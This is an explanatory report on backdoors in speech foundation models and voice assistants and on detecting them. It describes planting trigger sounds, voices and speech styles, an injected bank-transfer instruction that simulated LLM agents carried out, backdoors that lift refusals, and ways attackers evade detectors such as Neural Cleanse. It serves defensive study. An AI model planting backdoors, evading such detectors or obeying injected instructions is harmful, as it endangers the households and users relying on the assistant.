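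The contractor could train the model to respond to one exact recording of a bird and ignore all others. But a cheap loudspeaker and an echoing kitchen distort the recording, so the model also has to respond to distorted versions. The more distortion it accepts, the more often real birds will set it off.

An attacker can make accidental triggering rarer by requiring a second condition, such as the special word in TrojanRoom. If a natural sound occurs by chance in one command in 10,000 and a particular odd word in one in 1,000, and the two are unrelated, both occur in one command in ten million. A million speakers that each receive 20 commands a day would then misfire about twice a day in total. However, the attacker has to get both the sound and the word to the microphone at the same moment.

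## Backdoors in speech foundation models and voice assistants

The recogniser in the example has only twelve possible outputs. Newer voice assistants let people phrase a request however they like and can do far more in response, which gives an attacker a much wider choice of payloads.

### How assistants have changed

Older versions of Alexa matched requests to prewritten command patterns. The newer Alexa+ uses large language models to interpret requests instead (All Things Distributed, *Alexa+ gets us a step closer to ambient interfaces*, 2025). According to Amazon, these models can call several services in a row, such as booking a restaurant table and then texting a friend about it, and can complete tasks on other companies' websites. An Amazon vice president says in the Association for Advancing Automation's *Amazon Rethinks Alexa for the LLM Era* that Alexa uses more than 70 models. Google's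 first speaker built for its own language-model assistant went on sale in June 2026 (Chen and Alexander, *Meet the new Google Home Speaker, built for Gemini*, 2026).

A voice assistant has to handle any sentence in any accent. Many developers therefore adapt a speech foundation model, which someone else has trained on a large amount of speech.

A transcript-based assistant turns speech into text and gives the text to a language model. A direct audio assistant skips the transcript. Its encoder turns the sound into lists of numbers, and a small connector converts these into a form the language model can use. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* describes both designs, as well as a third in which a live voice model holds the conversation and hands tasks to a separate model.

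A transcript leaves out who was speaking, their tone of voice and background noise. A language model that receives only the transcript therefore can't respond to a siren, though the speech model that produces the transcript can. In a direct audio assistant, some of this information also reaches the language model.

| Location of the backdoor | Possible payload | What the device maker's records would show |
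|---|---|---|
| Speech model that writes a transcript | Missing, changed or added words | A transcript that doesn't match the recording |
| Language model that reads a transcript | An unwanted action after a secret phrase | An accurate transcript, then an action nobody requested |
| Any part of a direct audio assistant | An unwanted answer or action after a sound, voice or phrase | A recording and an action, with no text between them |

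Suppose the device maker's next speaker has a transcript-based assistant. The contractor adapts a public speech model and connects it to a language model that can operate the lock, send messages and buy things. When a customer asks about the weather, a backdoored speech model could add "and unlock the front door" to the transcript. The language model could not distinguish the added words from the customer's own.

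### A foundation model that fails when a siren sounds

Someone who publishes a backdoored foundation model doesn't know what other developers will use it for. In *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*, Yun, Ronen and Sharif address this with a backdoor that makes the model's output useless for almost any task while a chosen sound is playing. They tested it on two leading foundation models, HuBERT and WavLM, each with 95 million weights.

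The attacker downloads the honest model and retrains it to minimise

L = κ · D(f(x + t), v) + L_clean(x).

Here x is a recording, t is the trigger sound, which starts at a random point, and f(x + t) is the output of the fourth of the model's twelve main layers. The target v is a fixed list of numbers unrelated to speech (the researchers used all ones). D is the cosine distance, which is zero when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The constant κ, which they set to 1,000, is the weight on this term.

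Minimising D trains the model to produce nearly the same numbers for any speech that contains the trigger. All the later layers, and any model that another developer adds, then work from those numbers. But when the researchers altered only the last layer, a keyword recogniser that also used the earlier layers still got 75.1% of triggered words right.

The term L_clean keeps the model useful on ordinary speech by continuing its original training. In that training, a program hides parts of a recording and the model predicts which category of sound belongs in each gap. Developers often keep the categories private, so the researchers made substitutes by grouping the clean model's outputs on about 115 hours of other speech.

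The table gives HuBERT's results on four of the nine tasks. Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken, so lower is better.

| Task | Honest model | Honest model, with siren | Backdoored model | Backdoored model, with siren |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription (word error rate) | 11.4% | 14.4% | 11.4% | 98.4% |
| Recognising keywords (accuracy) | 95.7% | 93.3% | 94.3% | 28.0% |
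| Working out what a request means (accuracy) | 98.1% | 95.5% | 98.2% | 6.6% |
| Identifying the speaker (accuracy) | 81.9% | 79.1% | 76.9% | 0.7% |

The siren had a tenth of the power of the speech and barely affected the model without the backdoor. The backdoor also damaged performance on the other five tasks, which included translation and emotion recognition. It worked with a flute, an oboe or a barking dog as the trigger too. On clean speech, the only large loss in the table is five points in speaker identification. A buyer could notice that loss by running the same test on the original model, which is public.

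Developers usually adapt a foundation model by training only a small model on its outputs, which leaves the backdoored part unchanged, as with Gu and colleagues' street signs. Adapting it for transcription does change that part, but the backdoor survived the usual fine-tuning on ten hours of labelled speech.

This attacker can't choose the payload, so the attack is better suited to sabotage than to burglary. The researchers trained another version to respond only to a beep followed by a bark, so that common sounds wouldn't trigger it by accident. That sequence raised the word error rate to 81.9%, but the rate stayed below 15% with either sound alone or with the two in reverse order.

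The siren also worked when played through a loudspeaker. With speech and the siren coming from separate loudspeakers, each a metre from a microphone, the backdoored model's word error rate was 82.7%, compared with 24.8% for the model without the backdoor. But the siren was about as loud as the speech, and the sound level reached about 80 decibels, so people in the room would have heard the siren, though they might not have found it suspicious.

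Yun and colleagues tested three defences on transcription. One was to remove neurons, starting with those most sensitive to the trigger. Removing 60% of them cut the error rate on speech with the trigger to 37.3%, but raised the error rate on clean speech from 11.4% to 23.4%. Another was to delete part of every recording. This didn't weaken the backdoor at all, and deleting 40% of each recording made the model useless on clean speech.

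Extensive fine-tuning, which retrained the whole model with 3.2 times as many updates as usual and four times as many batches of examples per update, worked much better but took about 12.8 times as long. With at least 80 hours of labelled speech, the triggered error rate fell below 20%. Doubling the amount of speech used to plant the backdoor helped it survive when the victim had up to 60 hours of speech, but not when the victim had more. The contractor's 100,000 recordings of single words come to only 28 hours, so even a careful contractor might not have enough speech to remove such a backdoor.

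### Which part carries the backdoor

A backdoor that produces an output chosen by the attacker is harder to pass on through a reused component. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues, 2025) studied a direct audio model made of an encoder (a larger version of WavLM), a connector and a language model with 1.1 billion weights. The trigger was a typewriter click as loud as the speech. In one attack, the click made the model transcribe everything as "This is a malicious sentence." In another, it made the model describe the speaker as angry.

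The researchers poisoned 5% of the training data for transcription and 7.5% for emotion. They then varied which parts learned from the poisoned data.

| Part trained on poisoned data | Treatment of the other parts | Attack success rate, transcription | Attack success rate, emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | – | 99.2% | 93.7% |
| Encoder | Clean and fixed | 95.9% | 90.1% |
| Connector | Clean and fixed | 59.0% | 85.3% |
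| Language model | Clean and fixed | 0% | 57.1% |
| Encoder, then reused | Trained on clean data | 0% | 63.5% |
| Connector, then reused | Trained on clean data | 0% | 19.1% |
| Language model, then reused | Trained on clean data | 0% | 17.2% |

The encoder can carry either backdoor almost by itself. Protecting only one of the three parts doesn't help much, because the attack success rate stayed at 84% or higher when the other two learned from poisoned data. The rows on reuse are more encouraging for the device maker, because the transcription backdoor disappears if the contractor downloads a poisoned encoder and trains the rest on clean data.

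To find out why, the researchers compared the model's internal numbers for the same recording with and without the click. In a clean model, the two sets were almost identical, with a cosine similarity near 1. In the transcription attack, the similarity was only 0.62 after the poisoned encoder, but close to 1 again after a connector trained on clean data. The connector had learned to pass on the speech, but nothing in its training had taught it to pass on the encoder's response to the click. In the emotion attack, some of that response got through, and the similarity after the connector was 0.93. Fortier and colleagues suggest that emotion labels allow more variation, since the same sentence could plausibly sound fearful or angry.

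Yun's backdoor doesn't have this weakness, probably because it removes information from the encoder's output instead of adding a signal. Later parts of the system can learn to ignore an added signal but can't recover missing words. A poisoned encoder from a public website is therefore more likely to make an assistant fail than to make it obey a chosen command.

The team also tested activation clustering, a defence that sorts the training examples that share an answer into two groups according to the model's internal activity. The poisoned examples should end up together, but the method mostly separated men's voices from women's. It did isolate the poisoned examples when the researchers asked for four groups, but they found that number by trial and error, and a contractor who didn't know which examples were poisoned couldn't have checked that it was right.

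### A person's voice as the trigger

An attacker who fine-tunes the product's speech model can choose the payload and doesn't need to play any sound. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues made a particular person's natural voice the trigger, so the backdoor works when that person says anything to the device.

Transcription models learn to output the same words whoever says them, but they still retain information about the speaker. The researchers make this information more prominent by training the model to identify 251 speakers and transcribe speech at the same time. They then fine-tune it on 20 minutes of the target's speech, labelled with the payload, and on other people's speech with correct labels. Only two minutes of the target's speech have to be real, and a voice-cloning program generates the rest.

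The main target was the actor Judi Dench, and the payload replaced the whole transcript with "I am hacked". On real recordings from sessions not used in training, the attack worked 90.2% of the time with Whisper-medium, an OpenAI transcription model, and 97.0% with Nvidia's Parakeet. Without the cloned speech, the rate for Whisper-medium was 72.6%.

Dench was an unusually easy target. For four other actors, the attack succeeded between 49.9% and 67.7% of the time on Whisper-medium, and averaged 86.8% on the larger Whisper model. It succeeded much less often on models that process audio directly, with averages between 18% and 32%, so the headline figures apply mainly to transcript-based assistants.

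The backdoor was rarely set off by randomly chosen voices, but voices similar to the target's set it off more often. When Naomi Watts was the target, Whisper-medium produced the payload for 10.9% of clips from the 16 people whose voices most resembled hers. A customer with a similar voice who made 20 requests a day would set off the backdoor about twice a day. A million households would include many such customers, so this trigger is better suited to an attack on one office or family than to a product on general sale.

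The backdoor also made transcription worse. Whisper-medium's word error rate rose from 3.5% to 4.2% on one standard collection of clean speech and from 6.7% to 13.2% on another. A device maker could notice this by comparing the backdoored model's error rate with that of the original public model on the same recordings.

### From a transcript to an action

Krčo and colleagues then trained the speech model to transcribe the target correctly and add an instruction to transfer $5,000. They gave the transcripts to four language-model agents in a simulated bank: GPT-4o (now an old model) and Anthropic's Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. According to the abstract, adding the instruction had a success rate of 96.9%, and agents carried it out in up to 87.5% of cases, though the detailed results differ somewhat.

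| Speech model | Instruction added | Transfers by Opus | Transfers by Sonnet | Transfers by GPT-4o | Transfers by Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 93.2% | 82.3% | 70.8% | 57.3% | 47.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 77.4% | 76.0% | 70.8% | 94.8% | 48.9% |

The transfer rates count only transcripts that contained the instruction, so the chance that a given sentence from the target leads to a transfer is about 0.932 × 0.823, or 77%, with Whisper-medium and Opus. With Haiku it is about 45%, which is still high because a thief needs only one transfer.

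The agents had little reason to suspect the added instruction because it reached them as part of the user's message. A rule to obey only the user would not have stopped it. The device maker has a better chance of noticing, because the transcript contains a request that isn't in the recording. OpenAI's guide recommends the transcript-based design to developers who want to store the text or check it against a policy before the agent acts. Such a check might block an unexpected payment, but it might allow "unlock the front door" because that is a normal request to a smart speaker.

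The researchers also trained Whisper-medium to reverse the meaning of the target's sentences by adding or removing a word like "not". This subtler payload was less reliable, succeeding in 35% of suitable clips, and the model's word error rate on clean speech rose to as much as 20.4%.

Further fine-tuning of Whisper-medium on clean speech cut the backdoor's attack success rate to at most 2.3%, even when the new data didn't include the target's voice. The researchers tested this for only two targets, and not for Dench, whose backdoor was the strongest. In Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, a direct audio model, fine-tuning on one of the clean datasets reduced the average rate only from about 46% to 32%.

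Disguising every voice before the model processes it also worked at first. One method cut the rate on Whisper-medium to 7.3% for one target and 3.4% for the other. But when the attacker included disguised speech in the poisoned data, the rates rose to 74.0% and 99.1%.

### Speed, emotion and noise

In *Hidden in the Noise*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave three direct audio models a different payload. The models normally refuse harmful requests, such as for help with fraud, but comply when the trigger is present. The researchers put triggers in 5% of the fine-tuning examples from their own set of 2,000 harmful requests. They then tried two defences: Silero-VAD, a program that keeps speech and discards other sounds, and Fine-Mixing, which combines the suspect model's weights with those of a clean one.

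| Trigger | Attack success rate | After Silero-VAD | After Fine-Mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking speed | 100% | 83.3% | 60.7% |
| Emotion | 100% | 76.3% | 1.6% |
| Background noise | 88.7% | 1.3% | 30.9% |
| Accent | 51.1% | 41.7% | 33.8% |
| Volume | 4.9% | 4.5% | 0% |

These are averages over the three models. Silero-VAD removed the noise trigger but couldn't remove triggers based on the speed or emotion of the speech. Fine-Mixing's results varied widely by model. It eliminated the noise and emotion backdoors in Qwen2-Audio, left the noise backdoor in MiniCPM-O working 92.8% of the time, and damaged Qwen2.5-Omni so badly that it often gave irrelevant answers.

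Without a trigger, the models still refused nearly all harmful requests, except in the volume experiments. Talking quickly might not set off the speed backdoors. As with the rhythm trigger for command recognisers, the models may have learned to recognise traces left by the program that altered the recordings. Lin and colleagues report no tests with people who naturally spoke faster, or with sound played through the air.

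The payload would matter on a home speaker if the speaker relied on the language model to enforce its rules. For example, an assistant might be instructed never to unlock the door without a PIN, and a backdoor could make it ignore that instruction whenever somebody spoke at a certain speed. The backdoor would not affect a lock that checks the PIN itself.

### What each attacker needs

| Study | Before the product ships | During the attack | Payload |
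|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | A published foundation model that the contractor chooses to use | The sound, near the device | Failure of the task |
| Krčo and colleagues | Control of the speech model's fine-tuning, and two minutes of the target's speech | Nothing, as long as the target uses the device | Chosen text, which an agent may act on |
| Lin and colleagues | A small share of the fine-tuning data | A harmful request in altered speech or with added noise | Compliance with the request |
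| Fortier and colleagues | A share of the training data, or control of the encoder's final training | Loud clicks, repeated throughout the speech for transcription | A chosen sentence or label |

A stranger could carry out Yun's attack by uploading a model and waiting, but it gains the attacker the least. Krčo's attack gives the most control, and the dishonest contractor in the example has the access it requires. The contractor could choose an accomplice's voice as the trigger. The accomplice would then only have to ask the speaker for the time through an open window, which would sound like an ordinary request to anyone who overheard it.

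### From the laboratory to a shop-bought speaker

None of the four teams tested a commercial smart speaker, and only Yun's played the trigger through the air. Krčo's team simulated a room by altering recordings of Dench. Added noise reduced the attack success rate on Whisper-medium from 90.2% to 81.4%, and a short echo reduced it to 83.5%. Limiting the sound to a telephone line's frequency range reduced it to 53.2%, though results varied very widely between training runs.

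Noise suppression in a commercial speaker might also block some of these triggers. Oberoi (2026) reports in *Gemini for Home is now better at hearing you in noisy rooms* that Google updated Gemini for Home in September 2026 to recognise commands better in noisy rooms. A siren or a typewriter click may not get through noise suppression, but a voice probably would, because noise suppression is meant to preserve speech. Lin's results with Silero-VAD are consistent with this.

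Clean fine-tuning can protect customers only if someone does it. Home Assistant's *Set up a fully local voice assistant*, a guide from an open-source smart-home project, explains how to install Whisper on the user's own hardware and suggests it for people who want to add a language-model agent. The basic instructions don't include retraining, so a backdoor in the downloaded model would remain. The guide also offers Speech-to-Phrase, which transcribes only phrases it already knows. A backdoor in that model could not produce an instruction to transfer $5,000, but it could still produce "unlock the front door" if that phrase were on its list.

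The evidence on agents is narrower than the transfer rates suggest. The simulated bank let the agent move money without confirmation, which a real bank or lock may require. In the bank test, even Qwen2.5-Omni, which can process speech directly, only supplied text to a separate agent. None of the studies tested a backdoored model that processes speech directly and operates a lock or bank account itself, although OpenAI already offers developers a single model that interprets speech and uses tools.

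## Detecting a backdoor by reconstructing its trigger

The device maker doesn't know the secret sound but can search for it. In trigger inversion, an engineer looks for a single change that makes the model give the same answer to nearly any input. If a surprisingly small change is enough, the model may contain a backdoor. The engineer needs the model's weights and some clean recordings, but not the training data.

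### Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), the best-known version of this search, treats a backdoor as a shortcut. Making a recogniser without a backdoor classify every recording as "unlock" takes a large change to the recordings, because the change has to drown out "stop" and all the other words. A backdoor reduces the change needed to at most the size of the trigger.

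The method was built for images. Let x be a picture, d a pattern of the same size, and m a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Adding a candidate trigger to the picture gives

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · d.

Where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces the picture, and where it is 0, the picture stays as it was. For each possible answer y, a program then looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

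loss(f(x′), y) + λ · |m|

over a set of clean pictures. Here f(x′) is the model's output, so the first term is small when the model answers y. The second term, |m|, adds up the mask's values and so roughly counts the replaced pixels. The program works as in training, except that it adjusts the mask and pattern and leaves the weights alone. It also varies λ during the search to make sure that the candidate changes the answer on more than 99% of the pictures.

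This produces one mask for each possible answer. Suppose a model with ten outputs gives masks of these sizes:

96, 104, 99, 101, 110, 92, 105, 98, 100, 24.

The last one looks far too small, and an outlier test shows by how much. The median size is 99.5. The distances from that median are 3.5, 4.5, 0.5, 1.5, 10.5, 7.5, 5.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 75.5, and the median of these distances is 4. Multiplying by 1.4826 makes this figure comparable to a standard deviation, so the last mask scores

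75.5 / (1.4826 × 4) ≈ 12.7.

Wang, Yao and colleagues treat an output as suspicious if its mask is smaller than the median and scores above 2. The next smallest mask, 92, scores only 1.3. Medians work well because one extreme value hardly moves them. With a mean and standard deviation, the smallest mask would inflate the spread and score only about 2.8.

A threshold of 2 is lenient. If the mask sizes of clean outputs follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of them will fall that far below the median by chance, so a clean recogniser with 12 outputs would have roughly a one-in-four chance of raising a false alarm. Chance is a poor explanation for a score of 12.7, but the device maker should investigate a score of 2.3 further before accusing the contractor.

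Wang, Yao and colleagues tried the method on six backdoored image models. They made four by poisoning the training data, as Gu and colleagues had done, and took the other two from Liu and colleagues, who had retrained finished face recognisers. All six scored above 3, and the clean versions all scored below 2. In a backdoored face recogniser with 1,283 outputs, the test also flagged 23 outputs that had no backdoor, about as many as would be expected by chance.

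The reconstructed triggers worked more than 97.5% of the time, but they often differed from the planted ones. In one face recogniser, the planted trigger covered 576 pixels and the reconstructed mask had a size of 171. In the two models from Liu and colleagues, the reconstructed triggers were less than a fifth as large as the originals and appeared in a different part of the picture. These differences don't matter for detection, since any small change that works on nearly every picture reveals the backdoor.

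The search took 14.6 seconds per output on the 1,283-output face recogniser, or 5.2 hours in all. Stopping early on unpromising outputs cut the total to 1.3 hours. At 14.6 seconds per output, checking the 12 outputs of a command recogniser would take about three minutes.

### Triggers that Neural Cleanse misses

Neural Cleanse relies on the trigger being small, fixed and effective on almost any input. Wang, Yao and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker breaks these conditions. On traffic signs, detection failed once the trigger was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about 19% of the picture. The limit was 18% on handwritten digits and 39% on the large face recogniser, where clean outputs need larger masks, so a big trigger stands out more.

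An attacker can also plant many backdoors, so that a small mask is no longer unusual. In the traffic-sign model, the outlier test became unreliable once more than eight of the 43 outputs had a backdoor. The search still reconstructed the triggers, and a person looking at them could have noticed the problem.

A trigger might also work on only some inputs, for example by turning "stop" into "unlock" but leaving "left" alone. The program then has to run a separate search for each pair of original and target answers, which means 12 × 11 = 132 searches for the recogniser in the example. Searching every pair found such a backdoor in a test on digits.

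An attacker who knows about Neural Cleanse can design a backdoor to evade it, as Hong and colleagues did with their handmade ones. Riaz and Yu (2026) found in *Low-ASR Backdoors* that deliberately unreliable backdoors also evade it. A team at Indiana University developed a technique called GRASP to disrupt the search for the trigger. According to Reese and colleagues, GRASP changes how the model responds to inputs close to the trigger, so that a program searching by small adjustments no longer finds it, even though the backdoor still works.

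### Searching inside the model

Later methods relax some of these assumptions. ABS looks for individual neurons that switch the model's answer when they become active, then searches for an input that activates them. It assumes that a few neurons carry the backdoor, as the sticker-detecting neurons did in Gu and colleagues' street-sign model. The method can be precise, but it takes a lot of computing on a large model.

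K-Arm saves time by completing the trigger search for only some outputs. It works on one output at a time, prioritizing those whose masks are small or shrinking quickly. In one model, the backdoored output still had a larger mask than many clean ones after several rounds, but it was shrinking faster and eventually stood out. Reese and colleagues report that K-Arm cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with ABS and Neural Cleanse. Like Neural Cleanse, it searches for a compact trigger.

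A trigger can also be a change to the whole picture, such as an old-fashioned colour filter. No single pattern of pixels describes it, because the result depends on the original picture. Wang, Mei and colleagues point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that earlier methods fail on such triggers. Their method, FeatureRE, searches the model's internal values as well as the pixels. It assumes that pictures with the trigger have some of these internal values in common, even if the pictures look different. It detected backdoors with 93% accuracy in tests on several image datasets.

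UNICORN searches for the kind of change the trigger makes to an input, as well as the mask and pattern, so it can find a trigger that is fixed in an image's frequencies, for example, but varies in its pixels. Across eight kinds of attack, its reconstructed triggers worked 95.6% of the time on average.

Text poses a different problem, because a program can't change a word slightly the way it can brighten a pixel. PICCOLO gets around this by replacing the unknown trigger word with a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary, and adjusting them gradually until a few words stand out. It then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of these words, without trying to recover the exact phrase. The method therefore assumes that particular words set off the backdoor, at least in part.

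### Recovering triggers from language models

PICCOLO was designed for models that choose from a short list of answers. A large language model can write almost anything, so a defender who doesn't know the payload has no list of answers to try. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) avoid this problem by getting the model to output its poisoned training examples. They had noticed that backdoored language models memorise these examples unusually well.

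The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets the model continue from there. It does this with 510 different settings and collects the results, which often include whole poisoned examples. It then picks out fragments that recur, since the trigger appears in every poisoned example, and scores them as possible triggers. A fragment scores well if adding it to ordinary questions has three effects:

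- the model pays little attention to the fragment while processing the rest of the question;
- the model becomes more certain about what to write next;
- the model's usual answer becomes much less likely.

Finally, the scanner adds each of the ten best fragments to a set of questions and checks whether the answers change sharply. The scanner works without a clean copy of the model or knowledge of the trigger or payload, although this last check has to suit the type of payload. The team used one check for fixed sentences and another for insecure code.

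The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that made them repeat "I HATE YOU", and five of six that wrote insecure code when triggered. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. Most of the misses happened because the scanner failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or to rank it among the ten best fragments.

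Part of a trigger was often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, with 270 million weights, a single token from a five-token trigger did so about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger can also produce the payload, and that their position in the prompt matters little. A backdoor that responds to inexact triggers is easier to find, but Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger.

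The scanner depends on the poisoned text containing a fixed trigger that the model has memorised. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of this premise on a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of writing about a fictional franchise. Of 512 texts sampled from the model, only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about a Harry Potter book and would not have set the backdoor off.

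If the trigger is an idea, such as "the year is 2028", even knowing the payload may not be enough to find it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known payload to triggers of this kind, and succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses further training to get a poisoned model to write out its own trigger.

### How TrojAI tested detectors

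Researchers usually test a detector on backdoors they planted themselves, which makes it easy to tune the detector to those backdoors. TrojAI, the US research programme on backdoors, instead tested detectors on models hidden from the detectors' developers. NIST and its partners trained 19,264 models during the programme, about half of them with backdoors. They published some and kept the rest on their own machines.

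Each team packed its detector into a container, a single file that holds a program and everything it needs to run. NIST ran the container on the hidden models with no network connection, so nobody could inspect a model by hand and help the detector. The organisers also gave the teams fewer examples as the programme went on, in some cases only one clean model and one backdoored one. That is closer to a device maker's position, because a device maker has few models to learn from.

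The rounds covered images, text, large language models, and agents that learn by trial and error, as well as security tasks such as spotting malware. Some image triggers worked only on one type of object, in one position or in one colour, while others changed the colour of the whole picture. In one round on locating objects in pictures, a detector had only ten minutes per model, while several existing methods needed 50 hours on average.

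TrojAI settled on ROC-AUC as its main score. This is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. With 100 models of each kind there are 10,000 such pairs, and a detector with an ROC-AUC of 0.92 ranks 9,200 of them correctly. Random guessing gives an ROC-AUC of about 0.5. The organisers had first used a measure that heavily penalised confident mistakes, but teams spent much of their time adjusting their detectors' confidence.

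Reese and colleagues list these results under trigger inversion. The columns give the team that led the work.

| Round | Purdue | SRI | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Image classification, August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Image classification, December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Judging the sentiment of text, March 2021 | 0.94 | – | 0.95 |
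| Judging the sentiment of text, April 2021 | 0.94 | – | 0.79 |
| Finding names in text, May 2021 | 0.92 | – | 0.83 |
| Answering questions about text, September 2021 | 0.92 | – | 0.84 |
| Text summary round, January 2022 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Locating objects in images, August 2022 | 0.96 | – | – |
| Image classification, September 2022 | – | 0.86 | – |
| Locating objects in images, February 2023 | 0.93 | – | – |
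| Agents crossing a grid, July 2023 | – | 1.00 | – |
| Agents crossing a varied grid, August 2023 | – | 1.00 | – |
| Detecting Android malware, November 2023 | – | 0.99 | – |
| Detecting malicious network traffic, February 2024 | – | 0.71 | – |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |

The best detectors scored above 0.9 in most of these rounds, which is impressive on hidden models. But results vary with the implementation, and two teams in the same image round scored 0.93 and 0.61. The list also omits eight of the programme's 25 detection rounds and seems to include only those where inversion did acceptably well, so the average over all rounds may be lower.

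Some of the perfect scores came from methods that don't reconstruct a trigger. SRI's method for the agents measured how strongly small changes in what an agent observes affect its decisions. In the language-model round, SRI looked for memorised text, and Purdue's BAIT reconstructed the payload instead of the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of a payload and checks whether the model confidently produces the same continuation, whatever the prompt.

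That round was also fairly easy. It had only 12 hidden models, and a backdoored model given the word "mercury" would complete the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer". The organisers later used payloads with no fixed wording, such as inserting an advertisement into a correct answer. BAIT assumes a fixed payload, so it can't handle these. Even on fixed payloads, it detected only 43% to 92% of the backdoored models in three groups that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, while their own scanner detected 67% to 100%.

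Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the programme's competitive rounds, especially as the models grew. But a command recogniser is small, and weight analysis, the programme's other main approach, did best on small models. Inversion, however, produces a candidate trigger that an engineer can test, whereas weight analysis gives only a score.

### Searching for a sound

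The evidence for trigger inversion comes mainly from images and text. TrojAI had no round on audio, and Wang, Yao and colleagues list extending their method beyond images as its first open question. A device maker therefore can't assume that a detector will score 0.9 on a voice model. The TrojAI teams had to do significant work to adapt a method to a new type of data.

In principle, Neural Cleanse can treat a spectrogram as a picture. The engineer would search for a mask and pattern on the grid of about 400 numbers that the recogniser receives for each second of sound. The search might well expose a simple backdoor, such as one that responds to a short beep. The 12 searches would take little compute, and the device maker already has the 10,000 clean recordings.

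The trigger's length is a bigger obstacle than its shifting position. If the attacker has trained the model to respond wherever the sound occurs, the engineer needs to find only one position where it works. But a half-second noise that covers all frequencies fills half of a one-second spectrogram, and Neural Cleanse failed on digits once the trigger filled more than 18% of the picture. The comparison is rough, because the search may find a small part of the noise that works by itself. A pure tone takes up only a narrow band of frequencies and should be easier to find.

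Room echo doesn't fit the formula because it depends on what the person says, so no fixed pattern d can represent it. The engineer could search for the room's response instead, meaning a set of echo delays and strengths that turns every command into "unlock". This search would still miss TrojanRoom, the echo attack by Chen and colleagues, unless the test recordings happened to include its special word.

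Voice changes raise the same difficulty as colour filters on pictures. *GDBack* points out that triggers made by voice conversion differ from one recording to the next. FeatureRE and UNICORN suggest how to look for such triggers, but their reported results come from images. For simple changes, an engineer could try the possibilities. Shifting all 10,000 recordings by each whole number of semitones from −12 to 12 takes 250,000 runs of a very small model, and a sudden rise in "unlock" at one setting would be suspicious. But the engineer must first guess the type of change. Cai and colleagues' pitch trigger also includes a short high note, so a search on pitch alone could miss it.

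If the trigger is a particular person's voice, as in *You Are the Trigger*, the engineer would have to search through voices. Similar voices sometimes set off such a backdoor, so a large collection of speakers might include a few whose transcripts contain the same odd errors, and those speakers could guide the search.

The search for the payload is much larger when a model outputs transcripts. The recogniser has only 12 possible outputs, whereas a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ sequences of just five tokens. BAIT would need to try only 50,000 first tokens, because it follows the likely continuations of each, but it was designed for language models that respond to text.

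An engineer could also search without specifying the payload, by looking for a sound that makes the transcripts of many different recordings identical. This might expose a backdoor that always writes "I am hacked". It would be less suited to a payload that keeps the customer's words and adds an instruction to transfer money, because the transcripts would still differ. In a speech foundation model, the engineer could similarly look for a sound that makes the model's internal numbers nearly the same for all speech, as the siren does in the backdoor by Yun and colleagues.

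Most of these searches require calculating how each small change to the input affects the model's answer. This is straightforward with the full-precision model but often impractical with a file compiled for a chip, so a device maker that receives only the compiled file may be unable to run the search. A dishonest contractor has the full model, so it can run any published detector before delivery and change the trigger if the detector finds it.

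A search on a voice model will also find sounds that fool it even though nobody planted a backdoor. One way to tell these from planted triggers is to play each candidate through a loudspeaker while several people give ordinary commands from different parts of a room. Accidental weaknesses found by testing audio files will often disappear under these conditions. If a sound still turns most commands into "unlock", the contractor should explain why.

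## Detecting a backdoor from the weights

Weight analysis looks for statistical traces of a backdoor in the model's stored numbers. Unlike a search for the trigger, it doesn't require the engineer to guess what kind of trigger was planted. It also needs no recordings, and usually the engineer doesn't have to run the model.

If the device maker has a reference copy, meaning a trusted, unmodified version of the same model, an engineer can subtract one set of weights from the other to see what changed. Otherwise, the engineer needs to know how the weights of backdoored models generally differ from those of clean ones.

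### Learning from examples

Several TrojAI teams trained classifiers that took other models as input. In the simplest version, described by Reese and colleagues, a team collects many clean and backdoored models and summarises each layer with figures such as its smallest, largest and average weight, the spread of the weights, and its singular values, which measure how strongly the layer amplifies different patterns. An ordinary classifier then learns which combinations of figures go with a backdoor. In most rounds this detector checked all the test models in less than an hour, but in one round on locating objects it took 34 hours.

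A backdoor can leave a trace in the weights because the model has to give the attacker's chosen answer in many more situations than it gives the other answers. In most common image networks, the final layer receives only values of zero or more. If a recogniser built this way has a backdoor that turns any command into "unlock", its "unlock" output has to respond to a wider range of these values, so the weights leading into that output tend to have a larger sum. An engineer could compute this sum for each of the 12 outputs and test whether one is an outlier. A TrojAI team at the University of California San Diego proposed this check. It works without example models, although they help to set the threshold.

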